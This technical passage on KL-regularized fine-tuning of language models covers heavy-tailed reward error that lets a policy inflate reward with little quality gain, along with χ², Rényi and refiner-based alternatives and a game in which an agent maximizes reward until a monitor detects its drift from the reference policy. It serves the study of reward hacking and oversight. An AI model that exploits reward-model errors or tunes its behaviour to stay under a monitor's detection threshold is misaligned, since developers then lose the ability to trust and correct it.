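This bound is useless if the last average is infinite. That happens at every β when the score is heavy-tailed, meaning that its chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential exp(−ct).

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a small divergence offers no protection in this case. Let the reward be U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. If U is heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the reference policy, then for any M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε. The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, but it doesn't require error and quality to be independent. If V is light-tailed, a divergence near zero also keeps average quality near the reference level, so a policy can have an arbitrarily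 high average reward with almost no gain in quality.

To construct such a policy, choose a threshold t and raise the probability of rewards above t to c/t, keeping the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1, so its average is 2. With c = 10, the results are as follows:

| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it, before | After | New average reward | Divergence in nats |
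|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 22 | 0.082 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 22 | 0.00015 |

If the reward instead had an exponential distribution with the same average, these divergences could raise the average only to 2.9 and 2.03.

A second theorem, proved by Kwa and colleagues, applies directly to information projection. Requiring every output to score above a threshold is a hard constraint, and the I-projection onto it is the reference distribution conditioned on passing the threshold. If the score's error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average true quality returns to the reference level as the threshold rises, so even the exact projection selects only for error in the limit.

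Kwa and colleagues prove that if error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty makes true quality grow without limit. But independence is a strong assumption. In one of their counterexamples, true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for outputs within one unit of average quality and is zero for all others. Selecting ever higher scores then favors ordinary outputs with large errors. They give the limit of average quality as 0. It works out to 1, but quality stops improving either way.

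The heavy-tail result shows that bad policies with high rewards exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both reward and divergence would grow, in which case quality might improve too. They also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. A search for adversarial inputs to the larger model found only weak exploits. Using the best exploit 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

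A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post about the result, argued that training would have to sample the extreme outputs to learn from them, so developers could easily spot these outliers. The reply accepted this criticism but raised the possibility of future training methods that people can't inspect this way.

Bounding the reward removes the heavy tail, but sometimes this has a drawback. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose true profits are heavy-tailed. Clipping its reward would remove its incentive to consider very large gains and losses.

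### Divergences that penalize large ratios

The heavy-tail construction makes a few rare outputs thousands of times more likely. KL divergence increases only slightly under such changes because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref, whereas the χ² divergence depends on the ratio itself.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that χ² better indicates whether a reward model will remain accurate after training. If e is the model's error on an output, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

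E_π[e] ≤ √( 1 + χ² ) · √( E_ref[e²] )

Suppose a reward model overvalues a one-in-a-million output by 10 units and is otherwise perfect. Its root-mean-square error on reference outputs is only 0.01. A policy that produces this output 9.5% of the time has an average error of 0.95, although its KL divergence from the reference is 1 nat. Its χ² divergence is about 9,000, which allows an average error about 95 times the root-mean-square error on reference outputs.

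Other penalties also have explicit, though more complicated, solutions. In the next table, one output in a million is an exploit with a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. The same β isn't equally strict under every penalty, so only the large differences matter.

| Penalty or limit | Factor that multiplies π_ref(y) | New probability of the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| KL of the new policy from the reference | exp(r/β) / Z | 2.2% |
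| KL of the reference from the new policy | β / (ν − r) | 90% |
| Half the χ² divergence | max( 0, 1 + (r − ν)/β ) | 0.0011% |
| No output more than 10 times as likely | 10 for the best-scoring tenth, 0 for the rest | 0.001% |

The number ν makes the probabilities add to one. Under the usual KL penalty, it becomes the normalizer Z, an average that the developer can estimate from samples. Under the reversed KL and χ² penalties, the developer must solve an equation for ν on every prompt. The reversed KL penalty keeps every existing output at no less than 1/11 of its old probability here, but it barely resists exploits. The χ² penalty and the cap on the ratio resist exploits, but they also hold back rare outputs that deserve their reward, and they can set the probability of low-scoring outputs to zero.

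Zero probabilities are a problem for DPO-style training, which works backward from a policy to the reward that would produce it. Huang and colleagues therefore combine the χ² and KL penalties. The factor by which an output's probability changes then involves the Lambert W function, the inverse of xeˣ, and no output becomes more than about 1 + R/β times as likely, where R is the highest possible reward. Under KL alone, the limit is about exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 11 and 22,000. Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of this factor with the factor plus its logarithm. They prove that χPO can perform nearly as well as any policy that the training data covers well, but the best β depends on quantities the developer doesn't know.

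For bans and fixed rates, the choice of divergence usually makes no difference to the projection. KL and χ² are f-divergences, which average a convex function of p/q under q. By Jensen's inequality, this average is smallest when p/q is constant within each block. Conditioning and block rescaling therefore give a nearest policy under any f-divergence that is finite at that policy, and no other policy is as near if the function is strictly convex. The choice matters for rewards and for numerical features such as length.

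Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, reply to the heavy-tail result with Rényi divergence:

D_α(π||π_ref) = log( E_ref[ (π/π_ref)^α ] ) / (α − 1)

D_α approaches KL as α approaches 1 and equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2. Under a limit on D_α, the best policy multiplies the reference probabilities by max(0, r − c)^(1/(α−1)), a power of the reward's excess over a threshold c, and renormalizes. Zhang and colleagues prove that the limit keeps average reward bounded when the chance of a reward at least t units from the average shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to scale, for some θ > 0. This condition covers many heavy tails but not the 1/t² tail above. For that tail, a limit on D_α bounds the average reward for any α > 2, but not for α = 2, because the average squared reward is infinite.

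The theorem limits how much the measured reward can inflate, but it doesn't guarantee true quality. In experiments with artificially heavy tails and with adversarial tokens, higher-order Rényi penalties reduced inflation and kept the measured reward closer to a more trusted reward than the KL penalty did. Best-of-N sampling has a similar safeguard built in, because it can't make any output more than N times as likely.

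A network can be trained toward the same target by minimizing different divergences. Go and colleagues compared four on GPT-2. Minimizing KL(π||target) generally satisfied the preference best but produced less varied text. Minimizing KL(target||π), as Khalifa's team did, produced more varied text but satisfied the preference less well. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average, gave a good balance. When a text had to contain a certain word, Khalifa's objective performed worst of the four even when measured by KL(target||π), the divergence it minimizes, probably because its training weights vary so much between samples. The differences persisted in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

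### Moving the reference

The assumption that the starting policy is good holds less well as the model improves. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* argues that a fixed reference eventually holds the policy back. In its method, the original model receives each of the policy's responses and makes minimal corrections. If the corrected version gets a higher reward, the policy also trains to reproduce it. Good responses need no correction, so the constraint relaxes as the policy improves.

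In tests on dialogue and code with a 3-billion-parameter model, reward kept rising under this method while the policy moved steadily further from the original. With an ordinary KL penalty, reward leveled off, and with no constraint, training eventually collapsed. On four coding tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 25.2% before training, 29.3% after training with DAPO (a strong existing method), and 33.0% with the refiner added. Training with the refiner took 48% longer.

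The researchers compared the refiner with the KL penalty under conditions that favored the refiner. They raised the learning rate until training with a default KL penalty began to collapse, then tuned the penalty to restore stability. They wanted to study cases where the policy has to move far from the reference, so the results are weaker evidence about fine-tuning that needs only small changes.

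The guarantee in the first table also no longer holds when the reference moves, because nothing limits the total divergence from the original model. The refiner doesn't replace that protection for behaviors that don't affect the reward. If the refiner restored a missing confirmation request without raising the reward, the method would discard the correction.

### Setting the budget by detectability

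Developers usually choose β or the KL budget by trial and error. Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, derive it from a game. An agent deploys a fine-tuned policy and collects reward on each output until a monitor detects that the outputs no longer come from the reference policy. If the monitor's chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, the best test needs about

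ln(1/δ) / KL(π||π_ref)

outputs on average, a formula that is exact only in the limit of small δ. With δ = 5%, a divergence of 0.01 nats takes about 300 outputs to detect, and 1 nat takes about 3.

The agent's expected total reward is its average reward multiplied by this time, so the agent maximizes E_π[r]/KL(π||π_ref). The solution is the usual exponential tilt with β set to β*, the highest achievable value of this ratio. The maximum of the standard fine-tuning objective is zero at β*, positive for smaller β, and negative for larger β, so a developer can find β* by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. Each step requires a full training run, and seven runs narrow the interval by a factor of 128.

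The method doesn't remove the need for a choice. If the reference policy had a positive average reward, the agent could deploy it unchanged and collect reward forever. Harris and colleagues therefore shift the reward so that the reference policy's average is −ρ, where the developer picks the margin ρ. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then

β* = σ²/(2ρ) and KL(π||π_ref) = 2ρ²/σ²

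Doubling the margin therefore quadruples the budget. With σ = 1, a margin of 0.1 gives 0.02 nats and a margin of 0.2 gives 0.08.

Harris and colleagues tested the method with a single prompt, "Once upon a time", and a reward for longer responses. The selected policies fell near the point where further length began to reduce coherence much more. They also tested a monitor for detecting a company that secretly lengthens responses to charge more. The monitor trained its own copy of the policy. For Llama-3.2-1B, it needed 4 to 7 outputs on average, with false alarms in 1–6% of trials. A test that averaged over a range of β values took 6 to 20 outputs and raised false alarms in 9–20% of trials.

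Despite the paper's title, the policies were not hard to detect. With Qwen3-8B, a test that knew the deployed policy identified it from a single output every time. For this to happen, each output had to be more than 20 times as likely under the deployed policy as under the reference, so the divergence was probably above 3 nats. A budget of 3 nats would allow a behavior's probability to rise from one in a million to 26%.

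Detectability also has no direct connection to harm. If the only change is that a destructive command becomes more common, the monitor gets almost no evidence until the agent issues one. A developer who sets the divergence budget by limiting the probability of the harmful behavior needs a far smaller budget. Guaranteeing that a one-in-a-million behavior stays below one in 10,000 requires a divergence under 0.00036 nats. Raising the rate of confirmation requests from 90% to 95% takes 0.017 nats, so a developer who wants both needs a separate constraint on the rare behavior.
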